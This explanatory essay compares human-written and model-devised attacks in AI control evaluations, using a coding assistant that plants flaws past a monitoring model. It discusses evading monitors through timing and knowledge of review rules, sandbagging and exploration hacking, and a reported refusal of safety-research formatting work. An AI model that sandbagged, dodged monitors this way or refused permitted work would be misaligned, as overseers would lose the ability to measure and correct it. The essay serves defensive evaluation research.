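# Human-written versus model-elicited attacks in AI control evaluations

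## Who devises the attack in a control evaluation

An AI control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent serious harm if the model were trying to cause it. The safeguards might be a second model that reads everything the first one writes, a limit on which files the first model can access, or an engineer who checks anything that looks odd. Developers run these tests to support a safety case, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines as an assessable argument that risks are down to an appropriate level. While a model is too weak to cause the harm in question, the developer can argue that it is unable to. Once a model is capable of causing the harm, the developer can use a control argument, which is that the safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.

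The capable model in such a test is called the *untrusted model* because the evaluation does not assume that its intentions are good. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, notes that studies have not shown deployed frontier models to hold durable objectives incompatible with human safety, though models have taken harmful actions in experiments. Control evaluators take no position on whether a given model has such objectives. They assume the worst about its intentions and measure what would follow.

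A company might give an AI coding assistant several hundred small programming tasks a month. A weaker model that the company trusts scores each piece of code for suspicion, and an engineer reads the pieces with the highest scores. The company worries that the assistant will do honest work on nearly every task but plant a flaw in one, such as a rounding error in the billing code. To find out whether the checks would catch it, some of the company's staff, the *red team*, play the attacker. They have to choose an *attack policy*, a full rule of behaviour that covers what the attacker tries, when it tries it and how it carries it out. Putting a rounding error in the billing code is only part of such a policy, which also specifies what the assistant does on the hundreds of tasks where it plants nothing, since odd behaviour there could give it away too.

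### Why a test of intentions is a different test

Evaluators usually distinguish between a model's capabilities (what it could do if it tried) and its propensities (what it tends to do). A test of whether the coding assistant is well-intentioned measures propensity. Evaluators put the assistant in situations where it could misbehave and watch what it does.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) cast four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and gave them chances to quietly do worse work on safety research. An automated grader flagged a small number of transcripts as sabotage. Human reviewers checked a subset of these and judged them all false alarms. This is evidence in the models' favour, but Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage only where it is highly confident of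 not being caught, or might wait for a trigger that nobody tested. The models also sometimes suspected that they were being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning.

More of the same kind of testing may not close this gap, because the coding assistant could behave honestly on ten thousand tasks and still misbehave on the one it was waiting for. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is normally only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

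In a control evaluation, the red team decides in advance that the assistant will attack, and the test measures how much gets through. It matters who devises the attack because the assistant, which can't pass by behaving well, can still pass by attacking badly if the red team relies on it for the attack.

### From an attack to a risk estimate

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats control evaluations as a third kind of test, separate from tests of capability and propensity. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, counts them as a type of capability evaluation. The disagreement is mostly about labels. A control evaluation measures what an attacker can do against a particular set of safeguards, so the result applies to the model and those safeguards together. Redwood's framing is more useful here because it breaks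 the procedure into steps and shows where the attack enters.

On that account a capability evaluation produces a number that should sit above whatever score the model will reach on some measure of risk once in use. Redwood Research illustrates the four steps with an earlier control evaluation, *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*:

1. Specify a risk metric. In the example this is proportional to the number of backdoors (hidden weaknesses that let someone in later) that a model inserts into the developer's code over a deployment.
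2. Construct a proxy task, something that resembles the dangerous activity and is safe to run. The researchers built software problems on which untrusted models try to insert backdoors while monitoring and other controls are in place.
3. Elicit capabilities. A red team prompts the untrusted models to execute promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate. The researchers use statistics and game theory to get from results on the proxy task to a conservative estimate for a real deployment, where *conservative* means erring towards overstating the risk.

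The estimate depends heavily on the third step. Suppose the red team's rounding errors slip past the checks in 10% of attempts, and the company assumes one attempt a month. The estimate is then 0.1 undetected flaws a month. If the assistant at its best would have slipped past in 30% of attempts, the true figure is 0.3. Careful extrapolation can't correct this threefold underestimate, because statistical methods can account for a small sample but not for an attacker that wasn't trying.

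*Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tooling or training to make a model perform as well as it can on a task. Definitions differ slightly in the literature. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes techniques aimed at recovering a model's true level of capability, whatever caused it to underperform. Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what the model might achieve in deployment. It distinguishes between allowing for a human adversary who might improve a model by retraining it or building tools around it, and allowing for the model itself behaving more dangerously in deployment than in the test. A control evaluation mainly addresses the second possibility, and the red team's attack serves as a *bounding adversary*, a stand-in meant to be at least as dangerous as the attacker it replaces.

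Either way, the aim is to measure the model's best performance, not its typical one. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction for capability testing in general, where estimating an average requires large samples, but finding the frontier requires giving a system enough resources, and sometimes enough human help, to get past incidental failures. The distinction matters even more for the coding assistant, because one undetected flaw may account for all the harm, and its average attempt matters little if it can choose which attempt to make.

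### Three designs

Evaluators can divide the work of attacking between people and the model in several ways. Most fall under three designs, which differ in how much of the attack comes from the model.

In a **model-devised attack**, the evaluators tell the untrusted model what counts as success and leave the rest to it. The coding assistant reads the task, thinks of the rounding error, decides where it goes and writes the code. The result therefore depends on the model's inventiveness, skill, judgement of when to act and willingness to try throughout. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that this leaves the result vulnerable, because catastrophic sabotage requires consistently executing a plan with many steps, and a model playing the red team may think of a plan it could follow and then not follow it.

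In a **human-devised attack that the model carries out**, the red team comes up with the idea and instructs the model to implement it. The backdoor evaluation above is an example, at least in how the model is prompted. Google DeepMind's description also fits, since a human red team controls every untrusted model in the scenario and might, for example, try to modify a coding model so that it inserts backdoors into its output. The model no longer has to come up with the attack, but evaluators still need real effort from it because it has to write code that works and looks ordinary.

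In a **fully human-written attack**, a programmer on the red team writes the flawed billing code by hand and inserts it among the assistant's honest output, and the safeguards run as usual. The model contributes at most the honest output, so its motives can't weaken the attack. But the evaluators have to argue that the programmer's flaw is at least as hard to catch as the one the assistant would have written.

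### Why not ask the model for its best attack

Having the model devise the attack is appealing because evaluators want to find out what that model could do, and the model itself seems to be the best source for this. However, Redwood Research lists three reasons why the model might do worse in the test than in deployment.

**Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test or task. Redwood gives the example of a warden who asks a prisoner to try to escape so that the warden can see how clever he is. A model with hostile aims has a similar reason to hold back, since a strong attack in the evaluation could lead to closer scrutiny or prevent its deployment. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests, where a model hides a skill to escape restrictions, from sandbagging on safety-critical work such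 as security review, where it holds back effort that others depend on. Devising attacks for a red team seems to belong to both categories, because the attack reveals a dangerous skill and the quality of the safeguards depends on how strong an attack they were tested against.

Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators can detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, using *model organisms*, which are models built to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, without the passwords, had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With a further 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. The exercise gives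 no general detection rate, because it was small, had only one detecting team, and used models trained specifically to deceive. However, its tests had clear right answers, and the researchers note that sandbagging may be harder to spot on open-ended tasks. Devising the best possible attack is a very open-ended task, and evaluators have no known best answer to compare with the model's.

There is more disagreement about how likely such behaviour is in practice. Redwood Research judged the models of its day incapable of targeted sandbagging, and thought that prompting a model trained to comply with any request would be enough for the time being. But the DeepMind paper already cited work in which some models sandbagged in simple settings that gave them a reason to. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced far more awareness of being evaluated than its predecessor. A model would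 need this awareness to sandbag strategically, though having it does not mean the model is cheating.

**Harm aversion** can make a model hold back without any hidden motive. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and some reluctance may survive even in a version trained only to be helpful. An open refusal is at least visible, but a half-hearted attempt looks much like a lack of skill. The reluctance can also extend beyond attack requests. In one instance in the UK institute's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text strings because they described the study's test scenarios, and said it did not want to assist with research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. This is only indirect evidence, since the model was refusing safety research, but a model that won't format descriptions of an attack scenario is unlikely to write a good attack.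 Redwood Research expects harm aversion to be easier to train away than sandbagging, because it will probably show up across many dangerous tasks, while a sandbagging model could hold back on just the few that matter to it.

**Human imitation** is the least sinister of the three and perhaps the easiest to overlook. Because language models learn from human text, a model asked how to defeat a detector that reads models' internal activity may write what a person would write, without working out what it could do itself. The model may answer sincerely and still fall well short of its ability.

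More training is the natural remedy and often a good one, but a model could resist some forms of training by avoiding the actions they would reinforce, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Evaluators who prefer not to rely on training have people devise part of the attack.

### Strategy, execution and timing

An attack has three parts that can be handed over: strategy, execution and timing. *Strategy* is the plan, here to put a rounding error in the billing code and keep everything else clean. *Execution* is carrying out the plan, here by writing code that miscounts as intended and still passes for normal work. *Timing* is the choice of when to act, here on which of the assistant's several hundred tasks that month.

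Evaluators can fill each part of an attack (strategy, execution and timing) in one of three ways. A part is *supplied* when humans provide it, *granted* when the calculation assumes it at full strength, and *elicited* when evaluators measure it from the model. When the model devises the attack, evaluators elicit all three parts. When humans devise the attack and the model carries it out, strategy is supplied, execution is elicited, and timing can be either. When humans write the whole attack, they supply the strategy and execution, and they either choose the timing themselves or grant the attacker perfect timing.

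The choice can change the result substantially, even when the plan and the safeguards stay the same. Suppose the assistant, given the rounding-error plan, writes a flaw that works half the time. Suppose also that the checks miss about one flaw in ten on ordinary tasks but one in two on a few tasks with unusually tangled code, and that whether a flaw works is independent of whether the checks miss it. If the assistant picks its task blindly, a single attempt succeeds with a probability of about 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Assuming perfect timing, so that it always waits for a tangled task, raises the probability to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Assuming flawless execution as well raises it to 50%.

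Devising an attack is not entirely separate from executing and timing it. A plan with several coordinated steps is harder to execute and time than a single rounding error, particularly when the model has to act consistently across separate tasks without passing information between them. Supplying such a plan does not show that the model could follow it, and a model that fails to follow it may be unable to or may have decided not to.

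## When a human-written attack overstates the risk, and when it does not

When a company's own staff write the attack, the measured risk is at least as high as the real risk if the staff are at least as dangerous as the coding assistant. The company then doesn't need to know what the assistant would have tried. Otherwise, the real risk may be higher than measured, and the company has learned little more than how well its checks hold up against its own staff.

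The test result can't show which of these is true. When a flaw gets past the checks, evaluators learn only that this is possible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that a completed task puts only a lower bound on a system's abilities. To get an upper bound, evaluators have to show separately that the red team is at least as strong as the assistant.

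### Standing in for people and standing in for a model

Redwood Research calls elicitation *human-bounding* when the stand-in replaces people who might misuse a model, and *generalization-bounding* when it replaces the model itself, in case something the model encounters in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour. Evaluators use much the same techniques for both, but the two need different arguments.

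Suppose a developer worries that lone terrorists will misuse its model, and hires 100 full-time contractors to play them. Redwood Research reasons that the contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and that each is probably more skilled. Both groups can read the same published research on getting more out of models. Comparing their labour and skill is therefore enough to judge the risk, at least while the model and the tools around it stay the same. The contractors could not match the whole machine learning research community, which may later invent better methods. But as long as the software stays secure on the developer's own servers, the developer can rerun the evaluation as methods improve.

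The comparison works because contractors and terrorists come up with plans in similar ways, so the side with more hours and more skill should find attacks at least as good as the other side's. This reasoning doesn't apply to the coding assistant. Models often go about tasks differently from people, so the assistant may have a good plan that people would be unlikely to think of, however many the company hired. And if the assistant carries out the red team's plan, the quality of the code depends on the assistant's skill and effort, and a larger red team doesn't increase that effort.

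Redwood Research points out that a person can spend a week evaluating or constructing an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes, so people may keep up with models somewhat more capable than they are. The point concerns training data, but it seems to apply equally to a red team polishing a single attack. It is a reason to expect good plans from people, but it does not show that the model has no better plan.

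### The condition for a conservative test

The requirement can be written down exactly. Let v(s, e) be the expected harm when an attacker follows strategy s with skill e, while the safeguards and the timing stay fixed. Call the red team's best strategy h and the model's own best strategy m. Let e be the skill that evaluators elicit from the model and e′ the skill it really has. The test is conservative only if

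v(h, e) ≥ v(m, e′).

Evaluators measure the left side when the model carries out a human plan. They are worried about the right side, which they can't observe directly.

The best plan depends on who will carry it out. A plan that needs flawless code in five files might suit an expert programmer but be a poor choice for an assistant whose planted flaws work half the time. So the red team should pick the plan that would do the most harm when the assistant carries it out, which may not be the one its members would choose for themselves. Skill also varies by task, so an assistant may be better at what its own plan requires than at what the red team's plan requires.

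Adding and subtracting v(h, e′), the harm that the human plan would do at the model's true skill, separates two ways in which the test can go wrong:

v(h, e) − v(m, e′) = [v(h, e′) − v(m, e′)] − [v(h, e′) − v(h, e)].

The first bracket is the red team's *planning advantage*, or how much more harm its plan would do than the model's own plan if the model carried out both as well as it could. The second is the *execution shortfall*, or how much harm goes unmeasured because the model performed below its full ability in the test. The test is conservative when the planning advantage is at least as large as the execution shortfall. If elicitation is perfect, the shortfall is zero and the human plan only has to be as good as the model's.

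A red team has a planning advantage only if it knows something the deployed assistant doesn't or can do something it can't. It might read the documentation for the checks, or run the checks hundreds of times to see what gets through. If the assistant could think of the red team's plan and recognise how good it is, it would use that plan or a better one, and the advantage would be zero or negative. A red team that spends an afternoon working from the same information as the assistant has little reason to expect an advantage.

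### Three situations behind the same result

Suppose the red team gives the assistant a plan for planting a rounding error, and 15% of its many attempts succeed. Suppose also that every undetected flaw does the same harm, so the success rate measures harm. The invented figures below show three situations that would each produce this result.

| Situation | Human plan, as tested | Human plan, at true skill | Model's own best plan, at true skill | Conservative? |
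|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red team plans better | 15% | 15% | 8% | Yes |
| The assistant plans better | 15% | 15% | 25% | No |
| The assistant holds back | 15% | 30% | No better than the human plan | No |

If the red team plans attacks better than the assistant does, the company overstates its risk. With one attempt a month, it expects 0.15 undetected flaws a month, but the assistant would produce only 0.08 if it planned its own attacks.

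If the assistant plans better, the company expects 0.15 flaws a month but faces 0.25. The assistant may have followed its instructions with full effort, in which case further coaxing would not raise the measured rate. The company needs better plans, possibly of a kind people don't usually come up with.

If the assistant holds back, it succeeds in 15% of attempts when it could succeed in 30%, so the company underestimates its risk by half. The remedy is better elicitation. In this case the red team has already found the best plan available, so hiring more people to think of others would waste money.

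The company sees 15% in every one of these situations. If it ran the test a thousand more times, it would have a more precise estimate but still wouldn't know which situation it is in. To find out, it needs other evidence about how the red team's plans compare with the model's and whether the model was trying.

Planning and execution can also offset each other. Suppose the assistant holds back by half, as above, but its own best plan would succeed only 12% of the time. The planning advantage is 18 percentage points and the execution shortfall is 15, so the measured 15% is still conservative. Redwood Research similarly accepts some remaining underperformance if a safety margin accounts for imprecise elicitation. Evaluators who believe the assistant showed at least half of what it could do might double the measured rate to 30%. That would be just enough for the assistant that holds back. It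 would also cover the assistant with the 25% plan, but only by luck, because the evaluators chose the margin to allow for lost effort and knew nothing about plans nobody had thought of.

### Stronger attackers in cryptography and nuclear security

Other fields have long assumed a stronger attacker when they can't examine the real one. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, including that a cipher must not depend on its design staying secret. In its modern form, *Kerckhoffs's principle* holds that a system should be secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

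Cryptographers can't measure how much an enemy knows, so they follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume the enemy knows the full design, though not that the enemy has unlimited skill. The attacker still has to recover the message or the key, and most ciphers in use are secure only because nobody is thought able to do the necessary computation in a reasonable time. A much faster method of calculation could break such a cipher even if its designers had followed the principle.

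Cryptographers can also assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that one cipher, the one-time pad, is secure even then. However, its key must be as long as the message and can be used only once, so people who want to exchange a lot of data must first exchange an equally long key in secret. Most users therefore settle for ciphers that are secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

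The equivalent step in a control evaluation is to tell the red team how the weaker model scores code for suspicion and at what score a piece goes to the engineer. The closest thing to a key is whatever the company decides at random on the day, such as which unsuspicious pieces the engineer reads anyway. Knowing the scoring rules may give the red team the planning advantage it needs, but it doesn't fix the execution shortfall, because the assistant still writes the code.

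Nuclear regulators assume more capable attackers. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, tells states how to draw up a *design-basis threat*, a description of the attackers that a site's protection must withstand. The guide warns against leaving out a highly capable group only because it seems to lack a motive. It also advises states to ignore a site's existing defences when judging what an attacker could do, because an operator might later remove defences that the official threat didn't seem to require. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it assumed a weaker assistant because its current checks would catch a stronger one.

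The American version has been in Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules since 1979. The *Purpose and scope* section on nuclear protection in the Code of Federal Regulations requires plants to prepare for well-trained attackers who are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. These attackers have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and an insider's help, and may come through several entrances at once.

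Someone has to turn a list of weapons and skills into an attack. In the NRC's *force-on-force* exercises, a team of mock attackers tries to reach a plant's safety equipment and simulate destroying it while the plant's guards try to stop them. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, inspectors first try out attack scenarios on a model of the site, then use what they learn to plan several commando-style raids. Members of the US special operations forces help write the scenarios.

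The NRC supplies the strategy and the mock attackers execute it. The attackers' skill limits the test, just as the assistant's skill limits a control evaluation. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, plants used to make up their attack teams from police officers and security guards, sometimes including the plant's own guards, and the results were inconsistent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC introduced a force trained to fixed standards of fitness, shooting and tactics, and required it to be separate from the plant's guards. The special operations advisers also assess how well the mock attackers perform. Control evaluators lack a comparable check because they have no expert who can reliably tell, by watching a model, whether it performed as well as it could.

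The exercise denies the attacker the surprise that a real one would have. The NRC (2013) explains that a plant knows the date in advance, both for safety and so that it can arrange a second set of guards to protect the site during the mock attack. A plant could therefore pass the exercise and still be vulnerable to an unexpected raid. Using a very capable attacker with a good plan doesn't make up for the lost surprise in any way the exercise could measure.

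A design-basis threat can also be too weak. In the 1990s, Nuclear Engineering International reports, the US version assumed three attackers and an insider who could pass on information but not join in. It had changed little since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that the authorities would detect any larger conspiracy. The NRC later assumed a stronger force, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* dates the addition of multiple teams and entry points to a 2007 revision. For decades, regulators had a formal procedure for assuming a strong attacker, but they based the attacker on an untested belief about conspiracies. A human-written attack can likewise be too weak if the red team's idea of what the assistant might try is out of date.

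### The cost of assuming too much

The opposite mistake is to give the attacker so many advantages that usable safeguards look inadequate. Suppose the company will tolerate at most 0.1 undetected flaws a month, and the real figure is 0.08. If the red team plans better than the assistant, the test might give 0.15, and the company would reject checks that are good enough. It may then hire more engineers to read code, restrict the assistant to work that hardly matters, or stop using it.

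The effects of generous assumptions also multiply, even though each assumption may look sensible by itself. In the earlier example of the tangled code, assuming perfect timing and flawless execution raised the estimate tenfold. If the human plan doubles it again, the estimate is 20 times too high, and a real success rate of 2.5% is estimated at 50%. The IAEA guards against this by asking states to describe a combination of traits that could realistically occur together in one attacker, instead of combining the most extreme traits of several attackers.

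In the extreme case, the attacker knows in advance which pieces of code the engineer will read and can always put the flaw somewhere else. If evaluators give the attacker this knowledge, an engineer who reads half of the code does no better in the test than one who reads a hundredth of it. The company then cannot use the test to choose between them, although the first is obviously the better safeguard.

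The case for accepting some overstatement is that a company can see the burden of excess caution and look for ways to reduce it, whereas if it underestimates the risk, it may deploy the assistant, suffer harm that can't be undone, and find out late or never. Overstatement also provides a margin in case attackers become more capable. The IAEA suggests that states might design new sites to withstand stronger attackers than they currently face, because later upgrades are expensive, and it treats extra caution as a way to cover threats about which there is little intelligence. The argument seems at least as strong for AI models, whose abilities have been changing faster than those of armed gangs.

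The argument against a demanding test is that meeting it costs money, and the people who pay may turn against the test. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) describes how this happened in the United States. By 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had tested 57 of the country's 68 nuclear plants, and at 27 of them the guards failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. The industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC closed it that summer. It reinstated the programme only after staff objected and the dispute became public. When the NRC demanded more after September 11, the industry objected to the cost.

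The dispute continued in April 2026, when the commission's secretary told the agency's staff that plant operators would have a larger role in developing the scenarios (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). After the current round of inspections, the NRC is to stop running its own exercises and instead observe one run by the operator. The NRC (2026) says that it keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios, and that the change makes better use of resources. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the NRC, thinks operators will have too many chances to tilt the exercise in their favour. AI companies face the same conflict of interest when their own employees write the attacks, since a weaker attack makes it easier to release the product.

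This history is better evidence that demanding tests attract opposition than that the tests were too demanding. Lyman reports that only about 5 to 10% of plants now fail each year, even though the NRC has made the attackers stronger. Plants evidently could meet a harder standard, although the figures don't show what it cost them or whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. The IAEA accepts that there has to be a limit, and has each state set a level of threat above which the government, rather than the operator, has the main responsibility for protection. An AI company that leaves the strongest attackers out of its test would likewise have to say who will deal with them.

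Evaluators can save effort by starting with assumptions that favor the attacker, since these are easy to try. If the checks hold against an attacker with a carefully researched plan, perfect timing and flawless execution, the company doesn't have to measure the assistant's skill. If they don't hold, evaluators can replace one assumption at a time with a measurement and see whether the risk estimate falls far enough. Replacing flawless execution with the assistant's measured success rate might halve the estimate, but the new estimate would depend on the assistant having tried to succeed when it was measured.

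## Strategy: what a supplied plan covers

Strategy is the easiest part of an attack for people to supply. A plan fits on a page, and the red team can give it to the coding assistant as an instruction, such as to put a rounding error in the billing code and keep everything else clean. The assistant then doesn't have to invent an approach, so a low result can't be due to the assistant lacking imagination, writing down what a person would have tried, or withholding its best idea.

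Supplying a plan also helps against exploration hacking when evaluators train a model to attack well. Redwood Research suggests that if the model avoids a promising approach, people could tell it to try that approach on the task. They might not need to train the model on it, provided they can check that the model follows the instruction. Redwood also sketches an automated version, in which one model proposes approaches after being trained to imitate the strategies people suggest after long thought. Another model checks whether the untrusted model carries them out as competently as expected. If performance looks suspiciously poor, a person writes better actions to use as training data.

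A supplied plan can make a model's unwillingness to attack easier to spot, though it doesn't remove it. If the model has to choose the strategy and never proposes a rounding error, evaluators can't tell whether it failed to think of one or hid the idea. If they ask for a rounding error and get clean code, they know something went wrong. But the model still writes the code, so it can make the error clumsy on purpose, and evaluators may not be able to tell that this was deliberate.

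### What the red team takes on

When people write the plan, it bounds the risk only if they search the space of possible plans at least as well as the assistant would and their plans suit the assistant's abilities. If both conditions hold, the red team's planning advantage is at least zero.

The red team's planning is good enough if the assistant, carrying out one of the red team's plans, would do as much harm as it would with its own best plan. This is certain if the red team's list contains every plan the assistant would come up with, but it can also be true if the two lists have no plan in common, so the red team doesn't have to guess what the assistant would do.

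The red team also has to test its best plan. It gets no benefit from an excellent plan if it shelves that plan for a worse one, so searching well requires recognising good plans as well as coming up with them.

Whether a plan suits an assistant can depend on the assistant's speed as well as its skill. An assistant that can draft a hundred versions in an hour might do best with a plan to draft many and keep the best, even if a programmer would prefer to make one careful change and check it line by line.

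### What outside information adds

Tests of hacking ability give some idea of how much a model gains from being given information it would otherwise have to find. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) tests six AI systems, each a model paired with software that lets it use tools, on practice targets built at Fudan University. The web tasks involve finding and exploiting 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The post-exploitation tasks start after an intruder has a way in and involve spreading through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, most of them decoys.

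Liu and colleagues ran the tasks at three levels of help, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | Web tasks | Post-exploitation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of an entry point |
| 1 | Which pages have vulnerabilities | A map of the internal network |
| 2 | The type of vulnerability on each page | Specific weaknesses and other pointers |

The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks at level 0, averaged over three attempts. With more concrete hints, its success rate rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the post-exploitation tasks.

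The most helpful hints differed between the two kinds of task. On the web tasks, most systems improved a great deal when told which pages to look at, by as much as 21.8 percentage points. Knowing the type of vulnerability produced smaller and less consistent gains. This fits how systems failed without hints, when they tended to stay on the obvious pages. GPT-5.5, for example, found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

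On the post-exploitation tasks, a map of the network helped several systems only a little, because they still had to work out which machines mattered and link several steps together. More specific hints helped more clearly. Liu and colleagues also tried a system designed for security testing on some of the hardest cases without hints. It failed too, so better tools for organising an attack apparently didn't make up for not knowing where to go next.

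Repeated attempts brought GPT-5.5 nearly as far as hints did. If a task counts as solved when any of the three unaided attempts succeeds, the model's scores rise to 28.2% on the web tasks and 43.9% on the post-exploitation tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the hinted averages, and the extra tasks solved may not be the ones that hints helped it solve. But they suggest that the model could often work out an approach by itself, though not reliably. If so, outside information would help most when the attacker gets only one attempt, as the coding assistant might.

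A hint is a fact about the target, such as that the checks often miss flaws in tangled code, while a strategy is a decision about what to do, such as to wait for tangled code and put a rounding error in it. A plan may help more than a hint because it also settles the order of the steps. It may also help less, because the people who wrote the hints in these tests had built the targets and knew the answers, whereas a red team's plan may be wrong. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can fall well short of its potential for lack of information, which gives evaluators a reason to supply what they know. The results don't show how much a typical red team's plan would add.

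Hints also don't determine whether a model will cooperate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 post-exploitation runs at level 0, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its success rate. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring skill, but an evaluator who excluded them when testing a red team's plan would be assuming that the deployed model never refuses, which is the cautious assumption.

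### Choosing a plan before anyone has tried it

A red team usually has more ideas than it can test thoroughly, so its members read through the list and keep the ones that look promising. Research on scientific ideas suggests that they may choose badly. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language models. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea from that person's preferred topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Reviewers scored the ideas before anyone carried them out. The researchers then spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Different reviewers, all experts, scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

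Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After the experiments, the model's ideas scored 4.1 for effectiveness and the human ideas still scored 4.8. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures used in both rounds of review.

Si and colleagues are careful about the reversal because the human ideas' lead after execution is not statistically significant when each idea is counted once. The study therefore doesn't establish that people had better ideas. It provides stronger evidence that reading an idea is a poor way to judge it. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the model's ideas that had excited reviewers more before execution tended to excite them less afterwards.

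This seems to be mostly because reviewers judged proposals and results differently. When they had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting that would be. When they had results, they noticed that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or had never been compared fairly. Changes made along the way explain little, since the researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. The conclusions also stayed the same without the six model ideas whose planned human evaluations had been replaced with automated ones.

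A red team that judges its own plans by reading them has much the same problem as the first set of reviewers. It may favor a plan that depends on an unlikely step, or pass over a dull one that works. Suppose it has ten plans, nine of which succeed in 5% of attempts and one in 25%. If the team learns nothing from reading them about which is best, its pick will have an expected success rate of 7%. It can find the plan that succeeds 25% of the time by trying them all often enough.

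Trying a plan on a coding assistant takes mostly machine time, whereas Si and colleagues needed over 100 hours of skilled work for each idea. A red team can therefore test many plans briefly and then concentrate on the best few.

The study is weaker evidence on whether people or models make better attack plans. It covered only techniques for prompting language models, and the model that generated the ideas is old by 2026 standards. People also carried out every idea, so the scores reflect how well an idea works when a person executes it and give little indication of whether a plan suits a model.

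### Where people and models look for ideas

Even a thorough red team can test only the plans it thinks of. If people and models tend to come up with different kinds of plan, a long list of human plans may include few of the kind a model would produce. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this kind of difference in science. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that the paper had built on and asked nine language models to propose a new idea from those works. They then used an AI model, which they had checked against two human judges on 150 papers, to sort the human and model ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

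The models justified between 47.1% and 64.2% of their ideas by the need to link separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas and 5.1% of the human ones. People more often proposed replacing a specific component that wasn't working or separating two things that earlier work had treated as one.

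Chen, Zhao and Cohan measure the spread of ideas with normalised entropy. If p(c) is the share of ideas in category c, and there are seven categories, this is

H = −(1 / log₂ 7) × Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

The score equals 1 when the ideas are spread evenly over the categories and 0 when they all fall into one. For motivations, the human ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas between 0.55 and 0.76. A narrower set of ideas wasn't always lower in quality. On the automated ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more specific than the human authors about the problem it was addressing, even though its ideas were concentrated in fewer categories.

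Reasoning at length before answering made matters worse for the two models tested with it. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of ideas motivated by linking separate work from 49.7% to 71.1%. Given the same earlier works, two models from different companies also produced ideas that were closer to each other than either was to the human idea, by a standard measure of similarity in meaning.

A narrow range of plans is easier for a red team to cover, but the model's plans also tend to be of a different kind from the red team's. If attack plans followed the same pattern as research ideas, about six of 50 plans written by a red team would connect separate things, compared with 24 to 32 of 50 written by a model. The model would therefore be more likely to find the most harmful plan if that plan is of this kind. Because the risk depends on the most harmful plan, having a wider variety of weaker plans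 gives the red team little protection.

The comparison probably also favors people. The human ideas came from 11,683 peer-reviewed papers by thousands of research groups, while each model answered a single prompt once. A red team of six colleagues who trained in the same field may have a much narrower range of ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan warn that interactive systems or different prompts might reduce the gap. Nobody has shown that a preference for combining research ideas carries over to attacks.

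If two models from different companies have similar ideas, evaluators could ask a trusted model for plans to get some sense of what plans an untrusted one would consider. They would have to allow for a more capable model having ideas that the trusted one can't come up with.

### Plans that people would not guess

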